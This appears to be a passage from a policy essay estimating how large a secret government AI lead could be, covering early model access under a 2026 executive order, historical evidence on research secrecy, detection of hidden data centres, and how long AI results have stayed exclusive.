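These papers and tenders come from the parts of the military that publish. A more secret unit could be doing better, and the Chinese government might be able to demand models from companies before release. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The military would need to get China's best models more than seven months early just to match what Americans could already buy.

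### Models inside companies

If governments are mostly waiting for companies, the companies probably have the largest hidden lead. Delaney and Acharya call the companies' internal models America's greatest technological advantage. They also wrote in 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind" because they could not track what those models could do.

The time between internal use and release is known for only a few models. The clearest case is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Selected partners received Claude Mythos Preview in April, about two months before the public got a model of that class. At a rate of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's head start of about four months equals five points.

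Mythos Preview was also unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, a task that governments care about. Anthropic said the model had found thousands, and it could also work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Outsiders know less about an OpenAI model that is good at mathematics. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts that the model had written, but did not release the model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. OpenAI had already used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. So the company had been using the model for at least several weeks, perhaps much longer.

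The manuscripts are good evidence of a lead in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether the model is also ahead at writing software, planning or any other work that a general lead would require.

A restricted model isn't always better than the models already on sale. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to a limited group. On the October index from Artificial Analysis, it ranked below models that Anthropic and OpenAI already sold. By that measure, someone with early access only to Argon would have had a weaker model than an ordinary customer of either rival.

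Companies also have reasons unrelated to quality for withholding models. A model may be too expensive to offer to millions of people, or may need more safety testing. The number of unreleased models is therefore a poor guide to how far they are ahead of public ones.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government has tried to get access to such models earlier. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Mondaq attributes the change of policy to models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government use their models for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

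The order gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a procedure with the following parts:

- Officials develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold on it.
- The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
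- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Because the order's benchmark measures hacking ability, a model that was far ahead in biology or mathematics but ordinary at hacking would not reach the threshold, and the government would have no claim under the order to see it early. In practice, though, a model that is much better at one kind of technical work is often good at cybersecurity too.

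An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico as cited by SiliconANGLE. Companies may also find it hard to refuse. Those that stay out could face scrutiny and damage to their reputation, according to Mondaq. A government that cannot require a licence can still pressure a developer in other ways. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho).

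Officials finished the detailed framework in time for a meeting with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The order makes the benchmark secret, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), while those not invited did not know what the framework contained.

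Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework:

- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- leaves out open models
- limits how many employees may use a model during the 30 days, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it
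- involves officials from several offices instead of one agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for a safety test, because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get. But it shortens the government's lead, since a company may already have a newer model by the time the older one is nearly ready to sell.

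CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, a legal group, sued to obtain it and received 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Outsiders therefore cannot check how often or how early companies hand over models, or what officials may do with them.

### How large an access lead could be

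The order's 30 days are worth little on a general index. At 15 points a year, the gain is

15 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.2 points.

This is far too small for Epoch AI's index to detect, and about a twelfth of the lead that counts as "substantially ahead".

However, the 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. With Mythos, the partners had access about two months before the public. If the order had already applied and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had access a month before the partners and about three months before the public.

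The same calculation applies to the delays on military networks. The table assumes that the framework allows the full period and that progress continues at 15 points a year.

| Situation | Government compared with the public | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| The order's limit, if partners and public get the model together | 30 days ahead | +1.2 |
| The limit in the earlier draft | 90 days ahead | +3.7 |
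| The order's limit, plus two months for partners only | 3 months ahead | +3.7 |
| Hegseth's target for new models | 30 days behind | −1.2 |
| A three-month wait for classified networks | 3 months behind | −3.7 |
| An 18-month wait for classified networks | 18 months behind | −22.5 |

One government can be in several of these rows at once. A few people at the NSA may be ahead of the public, testing a model a month before the first partners see it, while a military analyst on a top-secret network is behind the public, waiting months for the same model. The testers are also limited in what they may do, because the order allows companies to set conditions on how officials use their models.

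A short lead can matter more than the difference in index points suggests. Suppose a new model can find a thousand flaws in widely used software that earlier models could not. Whoever has the model first can search for them all within weeks, then repair their own systems or attack someone else's. A lead of 30 days may be enough for that, though it would make little difference to research in chemistry.

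An access lead can also last longer if the government gets a less restricted version of a model. The Pentagon has pressed companies to provide their models on classified networks without many of the usual limits on users, according to The Jerusalem Post. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for military use on unclassified systems. Anthropic has offered national security customers a version called Claude Gov, which refuses less often when working with classified material.

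Removing a restriction can greatly improve a model's performance on tasks that the public version refuses, though it doesn't make the model more intelligent. This advantage lasts beyond release day, until the public has an equally good model without the restriction. People can train many of the refusals out of an open-weight model. Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the advantage should last about that long.

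Classified data, which the public would never have, could give the government a lead, but a narrow one. Hegseth wrote in his memo that no other military could replicate the data from two decades of American operations, and he ordered officials to make more of it available to AI developers and users with clearances. A company's model trained on intercepted messages or satellite images could become much better at interpreting them. Such data would probably do little to improve the model's mathematics or programming, though, and the government would have to repeat some of the work each time it switched to a newer model.

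A model that a company never releases could give the government the longest lead, but the order counts the 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so such a model has no date to count from. A developer could still offer access, and an agency could ask for it or sign a separate contract. The reported preference for versions close to public release makes officials less likely to see such models under the framework.

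Even then, the lead would last only until the public got an equally good model from someone else. Rivals have usually passed each record on Epoch AI's index within about three months. A government with exclusive use of one company's unreleased model would probably lose most of its advantage within months, unless the other leading companies also held their models back. If they all did, the public would rely on open-weight developers, which have recently been about four months behind. A full year's lead from early access would require those developers to slow down, or the companies to keep improving their secret models much faster than anyone else could improve theirs.

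## Whether secrecy slows research or frees it

A classified team's lead is roughly its pace of discovery multiplied by the time its secrets last. Secrecy may also change that pace. A government would need a larger team for the same lead if researchers do worse work when they cannot discuss it, though a smaller team may be enough if secrecy lets them try ideas that others avoid. In this section, "open" research mostly means work at universities and other places that publish. The frontier companies publish much less than they used to, so their progress is partly evidence of how secrecy affects research.

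### The case against secret projects

*The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) makes a well-known case that secrecy slows research. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, took the title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who believed that openness strengthens a democracy more than it helps its enemies. Kantrowitz was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and he did not object to keeping the positions of submarines secret.

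He used the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as trial and the elimination of error, and argued that secrecy damages both. A new idea rarely wins acceptance inside a hierarchy, so its inventor usually has to persuade people outside it first, which is much harder in a secret project.

Kantrowitz distinguished "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have a stake in. Scientists who work in the open can attack a cherished error in journals and at conferences. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, and the stronger side wins, however scientific the arguments sound.

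He expected secrecy to do more damage to projects that attempt bigger steps. Managers can plan a small improvement in advance, but a large one requires invention, and invention involves mistakes. On this argument, an AI team would lose little by working in secret if it were training a larger version of a published design, but far more if it were looking for a new way to train models.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts organisations. A 1982 executive order barred officials from using classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes, and he took that list to show what officials use secrecy for. This misuse spreads as people see their colleagues get away with it, but that takes years. A new organisation founded in an emergency can therefore do well in secret for a while, because its staff bring their standards from outside. He was convinced that the Second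 World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

The essay contains few examples and no measurements. Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness.

Most private companies develop products in secret, and many do it very well, which is an obvious difficulty for his view. He did not discuss this, but he said he distrusted operations subject to neither public scrutiny nor a free market, which suggests an answer. A company that clings to a bad idea eventually loses customers, a check that a classified team does not face.

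A secret team can partly replace outside criticism by privately scoring its models on public benchmarks. But a low score doesn't show which of the director's favourite ideas is to blame, and the director can always choose an easier test.

Kantrowitz's claim that the harm grows over decades is also doubtful. GCHQ was founded in 1919 and had worked in secret for half a century when Ellis and Cocks came up with public-key encryption. The NSA was founded in 1952 and knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Secrecy doesn't seem to have ruined either agency. They might have done better in the open, and larger budgets could have hidden a decline. Their failures are also more likely than their successes to have stayed secret. Even so, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a steady decline, and Kantrowitz offered no evidence of one. If the harm from secrecy stays constant, a state can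 accept it for as long as the results seem worth it.

Kantrowitz's best evidence came from Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, who had objected to public research on cryptography because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that Inman was assuming a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets could find things that foreign agencies would miss. If foreign agencies could miss them, so could the NSA. Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, four years later, may have been something the NSA missed.

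### The case that secrecy protects risky ideas

In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) try to explain why intelligence and defence agencies that discourage staff from sharing ideas have produced some radical inventions, even though studies generally find that organisations invent more when staff share ideas. They argue that these agencies are inventive because of their secrecy, particularly internal secrecy, which means keeping work from one's own colleagues and superiors.

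In an open agency, a manager who hears about a strange or scandalous idea has to approve or stop the first tests, and he stops them because he will take the blame if they go wrong. In a secret agency, a researcher can run the tests without telling a manager and report them only if they succeed.

Their model has one researcher and one manager, who may want exactly the same things. Testing an idea has a political cost k, such as an accusation of waste or cruelty, and using it has a further cost c. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, while the other person bears only a fraction x of it. Let λ be the chance that the tests persuade the manager, and V the expected value of the idea if they do. The manager will approve a test only if

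λ(V − c) > k.

The researcher will run it secretly if

λ(V − xc) > k.

The second condition is easier to meet because the manager bears most of the cost of using the idea. Some ideas therefore get tested only in secret.

With the invented numbers V = 100, λ = 0.1, c = 40, x = 0.25 and k = 8, the manager expects 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6 from a test that would cost him 8, so he refuses. The researcher expects 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9, so she goes ahead. If the manager never asks what she is doing, he can expect a gain of 6 and a cost of only 0.25 × 8 = 2, so he is better off not knowing, even if finding out is free.

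Joseph and Poznansky expect secret organisations to abandon a larger share of the ideas they test, but to have more radical successes among the rest. There is a risk that researchers will invent their results, so managers need what Joseph and Poznansky call "unscrupulous patriots", people who are willing to run a scandalous experiment but would hate to give their country something that fails.

One of their cases is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, authorised it in April 1953, when officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had already mastered mind control. He set aside $300,000 exempt from financial controls and put a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, in charge. Gottlieb's staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including some whom sex workers had lured to a San Francisco safe house. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, died within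 weeks of being drugged this way. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter, but the investigators did not examine the whole programme. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

MKULTRA does show managers choosing not to know, but it supports Kantrowitz's argument at least as well. Outsiders would have stopped the experiments, and rightly, because the CIA spent about a decade on them, did terrible harm and got nothing it could use.

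CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, was a success. It began as an Air Force project, but the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, preferred proven technology and would not let anyone build even a mock-up without his approval. Officers then planned to announce that the project was cancelled and restart it covertly under the CIA. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which changed officials' minds about satellites. It is therefore hard to tell how much of CORONA's success came from secrecy and how much from the reaction to Sputnik.

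The U-2 spy plane, which Joseph and Poznansky cover in a supplement, is a better test because two organisations considered the same design. In 1953 the Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly at 70,000 feet. It chose designs from Bell and Martin and rejected Lockheed's, which had an unproven engine and no ordinary landing gear. General Curtis LeMay told the people briefing him that they were wasting his time. A small secret panel of scientists then studied the Lockheed design that became the U-2, usually in meetings of fewer than ten people, and took it to President Eisenhower, who approved it.

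But secrecy may not have made the difference. The panel's members were scientists from outside the Air Force who did not share its preference for conventional aircraft. After failing to persuade the Air Force, Lockheed found others willing to listen, which is how Kantrowitz thought new ideas usually survive.

More importantly for AI, all the comparisons are between government projects. The Air Force satellite project was classified too, and was "open" only in that the people running it had to tell their superiors and Congress what they were doing. The theory may explain how a secret agency can outdo an ordinary one, but not how it could outdo a company. As Joseph and Poznansky note, private firms encourage risky spending that a public agency may treat as waste. An AI researcher with a strange idea can therefore take it to a start-up instead of a secret agency.

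Secrecy would help more with research that companies avoid because it is illegal or would cause a scandal, such as training a model on intercepted private messages. That might produce a narrow lead in surveillance. The first tests would also have to be small, because a researcher can't hide from her manager a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

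Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured what happened when the First World War split science into two camps. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication; in 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, the Allied countries boycotted scientists from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

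To see how this affected research, Iaria and colleagues listed the world's university scientists and collected papers from 160 leading journals. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp with those in fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work more than American biologists had. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'.

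Some other results suggest that lost knowledge caused the decline:

- Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers held up, so scientists were probably not refusing to cite enemies on principle.
- The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.
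- The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half.
- The affected scientists also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

The comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole camp or field, and the scientists who had relied on foreign work were no more likely than others to die in the war.

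The 30 per cent is not a sound estimate of how much a classified team loses through secrecy, because the biochemists could not read the latest German journals, while a classified team can read everything the public community publishes. Its members can also go to conferences and listen, as long as they don't describe their own work. The war interrupted both reading and discussion, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from each.

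The finding applies better to knowledge that nobody publishes. If the best AI research now happens inside companies, a classified team without access to it is in a position similar to the biochemists'. But universities and open-weight developers lack that access too, so the team is at a disadvantage only to the companies.

Even a 30 per cent loss of output would not settle whether a secret team could outperform the public. A team that discovers a fifth as much as the public and keeps each result secret for two years has a lead of just under five months. If it lost 30 per cent of its output, the lead would fall to a little over three months. It could make up the difference by hiring 43 per cent more researchers of the same quality, if it could find them. Halving the time its secrets last would reduce the lead more, to about two and a half months.

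### Inventors under secrecy orders

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied inventors who could read others' work but not disclose their own, which is closer to the position of a classified team. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 filed. The orders covered inventions as different as radar and synthetic materials, and an inventor who violated one could go to prison for two years. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

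Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. The reaction was strongest among firms that were not doing research for the war effort, while large firms changed less. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time. Gross attributes this to a missing generation of inventions that would have built on those patents.

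According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which reports an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so the inventions from 1940 had generally been secret for years and those from 1945 for only months. A 15 per cent difference is not large for several extra years of secrecy, though inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways too, and citations are a rough measure of influence.

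The patenting results don't carry over well to a classified team. Firms changed direction because they could not profit from inventions they were forbidden to sell, but a government scientist draws a salary either way. The effect on follow-on work is more relevant. When a university group publishes a better training method, hundreds of outside researchers test, fix and extend it for free, and the group can use what they find. A classified team has to do all of that work itself.

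But a secret team's lead also depends on how fast outsiders progress, and withholding a discovery slows them too. During the Second World War this may have hurt the German nuclear programme. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, probably because his sample was impure. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had found in the United States that pure graphite would work, but at Szilard's urging they had not published the result. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered to a programme that was already short of money and people.

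A small AI team could not slow public research much by keeping its results secret, because most discoveries would still come from elsewhere. Secrecy at the frontier companies could have a larger effect, since they do much of the best work.

### Why the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project is the usual counterexample to the claim that secrecy ruins research. It was extremely secret and produced an atomic bomb within about three years. Kantrowitz could reply that it was a new organisation, founded in an emergency and staffed by people who had learnt their habits in open science. It ended too soon to show what decades of secrecy would have done.

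The laboratory at Los Alamos was also unusual in employing a large share of the physicists who could have criticised its work from outside. A secret project normally loses the criticism of such people. Fermi worked there, as did Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Bohr came as an adviser.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted everyone to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to allow much freer discussion among the laboratory's scientists. New arrivals heard lectures on how the bomb was supposed to work, and scientific staff discussed problems from across the laboratory at a weekly colloquium.

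This openness helped when the laboratory's plans failed. In 1944, measurements showed that the gun-type design, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another, would not work with plutonium from the project's reactors. A few people had already been working on implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Many colleagues had doubted it until a visiting mathematician, John von Neumann, helped show its promise. Within weeks of giving up the plutonium gun, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion. The project had quickly abandoned a favoured design despite its secrecy, something Kantrowitz thought secret projects were bad at doing.

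Elsewhere the compartments were tighter, and Szilard blamed them for long delays. Richard Feynman, who ran a computing group at Los Alamos, later recalled that his technicians solved three problems in the nine months before the Army let him tell them what their calculations were for. They solved nine in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Knowing the purpose was not the only reason, since the group also found better ways to run several problems at once, but Feynman thought it had made them want to look for such improvements.

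A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much a project's size and internal rules could matter. Suppose 1,000 people in the world understand a problem, and each of them who sees the work has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. If n of them see the work, the chance that at least one notices the mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Who sees the work | Chance that someone notices |
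|---|---|
| An isolated team of 30 | 26% |
| One group of 35 in a project of 700 with sealed compartments | 30% |
| A project of 700 whose members talk freely | 99.9% |
| The whole field of 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

The calculation assumes that people notice mistakes independently, which favors the large project because colleagues tend to share blind spots. Even so, it suggests that a project containing most of a field loses little by keeping its work secret from everyone else. If the project is divided into sealed compartments, it loses most of the advantage of its size.

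The NSA fit the same pattern in the early 1970s, when it had a near-monopoly on cryptographers. No government could hire most of today's AI researchers, but relatively few have trained a frontier model, and most of those work at a small number of companies. A national project that merged those companies could resemble Los Alamos, as long as its security officers let the former rivals talk to one another. A team of 30 in an intelligence agency would be more like one sealed compartment.

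A government can also create critics inside a secret program. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Two classified AI teams could likewise check each other's work, but they would have to split the available staff and chips.

### What has happened in AI

Léveillé gives a rare first-hand account of restricted AI research, the kind of work in question here. He saw work on defence programmes suffer where the rules limited outside collaboration and researchers failed to engage with the wider AI community. But this is one person's impression, in an article arguing for openness, and he did not say how much the work suffered. Slow purchasing or a shortage of good staff could have had similar effects.

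His other example was Apple, which people believed had fallen behind in AI because its research was closed. BuzzFeed News' *Apple is the NSA of AI* describes a company where engineers knew only as much about a project as they needed to. Apple had tried to recruit Yuhuai Wu, a graduate student who later co-founded xAI. Wu worried that he would become invisible to other researchers if he went there, and he predicted that fewer talented people would join a company that did not publish.

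Apple had already begun to publish its research by the time Léveillé wrote. Its first AI paper appeared in December 2016, and it has since released many more, along with some open-weight models. Yet it had still not caught up by January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Publishing evidently did not make up for whatever else was holding Apple back.

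OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training method, partly for competitive reasons, and GPT-4 still had the longest lead on Epoch AI's index. So far, closed research has not prevented OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from staying ahead of open developers.

This doesn't show that secrecy made these companies faster, because they also had far more compute than most open developers and could read open research while contributing less to it. Much of their staff trained in a field where people published almost everything, so the companies may still be in the early period when Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do little harm. His argument was about decades, and they have been this secretive for only a few years.

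Their success is also a poor guide to how a small classified team would do. Each company employs hundreds or thousands of people who can criticise one another's work, although some companies now restrict access internally. Millions of customers find faults in their products. Researchers who move between rivals bring general knowledge of what works.

Recruitment has changed as well. Wu's worry about becoming invisible was reasonable when the best AI jobs allowed people to publish. Many leading researchers now give up publishing their most important results in return for very high pay and access to huge amounts of compute. A classified team would impose stricter silence and, on ordinary government terms, offer much less pay and compute. Los Alamos could at least appeal to scientists who feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

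## How long a lead could be hidden and kept

A classified team can keep a result to itself only until outsiders rediscover it, steal it or hear about it. Outsiders will try harder to do all three if they know a large project exists, so hiding the project would help protect its results. The project may be easier to hide from the public than from a rival government. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the headlines until August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had known about it for years.

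### Finding a secret data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre must be for inspectors to be unable to find it. They were considering treaties that limit AI, but a secret national project would leave the same traces.

Researchers conclude that satellites can reliably find computing sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site can be identified by its cooling equipment. It needs a row of cooling towers, which only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. Smaller sites are harder to identify because 1,000 chips can be cooled by the same kind of chiller a hospital uses, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

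The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

Larger sites have more features to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and even low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land. A one-gigawatt site takes 1 to 3.6 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so satellites have many chances to photograph it.

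Even so, Epoch AI's map covered only an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could check against public records, so the other 85 per cent isn't necessarily secret.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is their rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. They think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, though they cannot rule one out.

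The table shows what clusters of these sizes could do. It uses the same assumptions as Berg and Ho's estimate for a national project, including a 100-day training run.

| Hidden cluster | Power needed | Largest training run | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10–13 megawatts | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | more than three times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 H100s | 100–130 megawatts | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | slightly more than Grok 4 |
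| 1 million H100s | 1–1.3 gigawatts | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | slightly more than the trend for the end of 2026 |

If the largest public runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 3, they should reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. A team with 100,000 hidden H100s would be about a year and a half behind that trend in compute. Even a team with all the unaccounted-for chips would be only roughly level with the leading companies, so it would have to get ahead through better methods.

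A hidden site also falls behind as it ages. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If a site cannot draw more power without attracting attention, replacing all its chips after two years would make it about 2.6 times as fast. Over the same two years, the largest public training runs would have grown sixteenfold.

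Electricity may be easier to hide than cooling. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100s without connecting to the public grid. Even on the grid, a large, steady load doesn't prove that there is an AI project, because it could come from cryptocurrency mining. The United States has at least 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts.

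Spending is harder to hide as the project grows. At the 2025 prices that Berg and Ho used, 100,000 installed H100s would cost about $4.5 billion, which the US intelligence agencies could perhaps cover from their budget of just over $100 billion. A million would cost about $45 billion, which Congress would have to approve somewhere in the federal budget. Purchases leave records in China too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military published over three years. These show the military buying advanced American chips, though its most secret units presumably don't publish their procurement documents.

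### How much China could hide and for how long

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide under Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to register their AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. According to the result quoted in a reader's comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, China could, with a year's preparation, keep back between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median was 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the chips.

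*Introducing Plan A* (2026) calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan lets compute grow but holds back new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. One commenter asked what would stop the hidden team from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use.

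No such agreement exists, so a government could hide more today than these figures suggest. But it would be competing with companies that face no limits, and with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips it would probably fall behind.

Secret nuclear sites give some idea of how long discovery takes. Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar around 2001, and Western intelligence identified it only in 2007, shortly before Israel bombed it. Iran started its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2006 or 2007, and the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009. A working data centre gives off more heat than either site did, so it should be easier to find. But if discovery took three years, a secret project could finish its first models before outsiders were sure what the building was.

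### Hiding the work in a known building

A government can avoid most of these problems by using a data centre that is already publicly known. A tenth of a one-gigawatt site could hold 80,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the roof would look the same if a classified team took over that tenth. 404 Media notes that outsiders who have found a data centre may still not know who uses it.

Inspectors with access to the site's electricity supply could learn a little more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for signs of training in five-minute stretches of a site's power use, even when the operator tries to disguise the training. Under one rule, it flagged 68 per cent of day-long training runs within an hour, 95 per cent within three hours and all of them within six. Some other kinds of computing can also trigger it. A correct positive result would show that someone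 was training a model, which is normal at a commercial data centre, but not whose model it was or how good it was.

The remaining sign of a secret project is that its staff stop publishing. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

A similar silence would be much weaker evidence of a secret project today. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling results in 2022. The frontier companies now withhold most such details, so a researcher who stops publishing has probably just joined one of them.

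Researchers who leave their jobs without saying where they are going would be more noticeable, because only a few thousand people have worked on frontier models and many of them know one another. But of the eight proposals for AI treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where researchers work, while six include satellite surveillance. A government could also avoid such departures by leaving researchers in their current jobs. IBM's cipher designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret for the NSA while working for IBM.

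### How long AI results have stayed exclusive

Even if nobody notices the project, outsiders may reach its results independently. AI companies have often withheld a model or its method, so we can measure how long others took to match them. Here "the public" means people who can download a model. Rival companies usually catch up sooner than the public does.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the largest version, partly because people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released a model of the same size. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI had already published the method, so they mainly had to rebuild the training data and find someone to pay for the computing.

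OpenAI revealed much less about o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. When it released a preview in September 2024, it didn't explain the training in any detail and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from copying it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had scores similar to o1's in mathematics and programming, and published its method.

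| Result | Announced | Open model of similar quality | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-3 (text) | May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 |
| DALL·E 2 (images) | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (text) | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 |
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structures) | May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 |
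| o1 (reasoning) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |

The median lead is six months. The choice of cases and of what counts as "similar quality" is an editorial judgement, and a stricter standard would make some of the leads longer. The leads of GPT-3 and GPT-4 lasted much longer than the others, and both models needed a training run that few organisations could afford at the time. By contrast, DeepSeek says that turning its existing model into R1 cost about $300,000, so money was not an obstacle once it knew what to aim for.

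The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026 is at the short end of this range. The gap between countries is similar or somewhat longer. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. Epoch AI's average for the same gap since 2023 is seven months.

These times probably understate how long a lead from a classified result would last, because they are counted from the company's announcement, when everyone else learned that the result was possible. For o1, the count can start earlier. In November 2023, 14 months before R1, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made progress on a project called Q*, which Reuters later connected to the company's work on reasoning. OpenAI had presumably started the project some time before the report.

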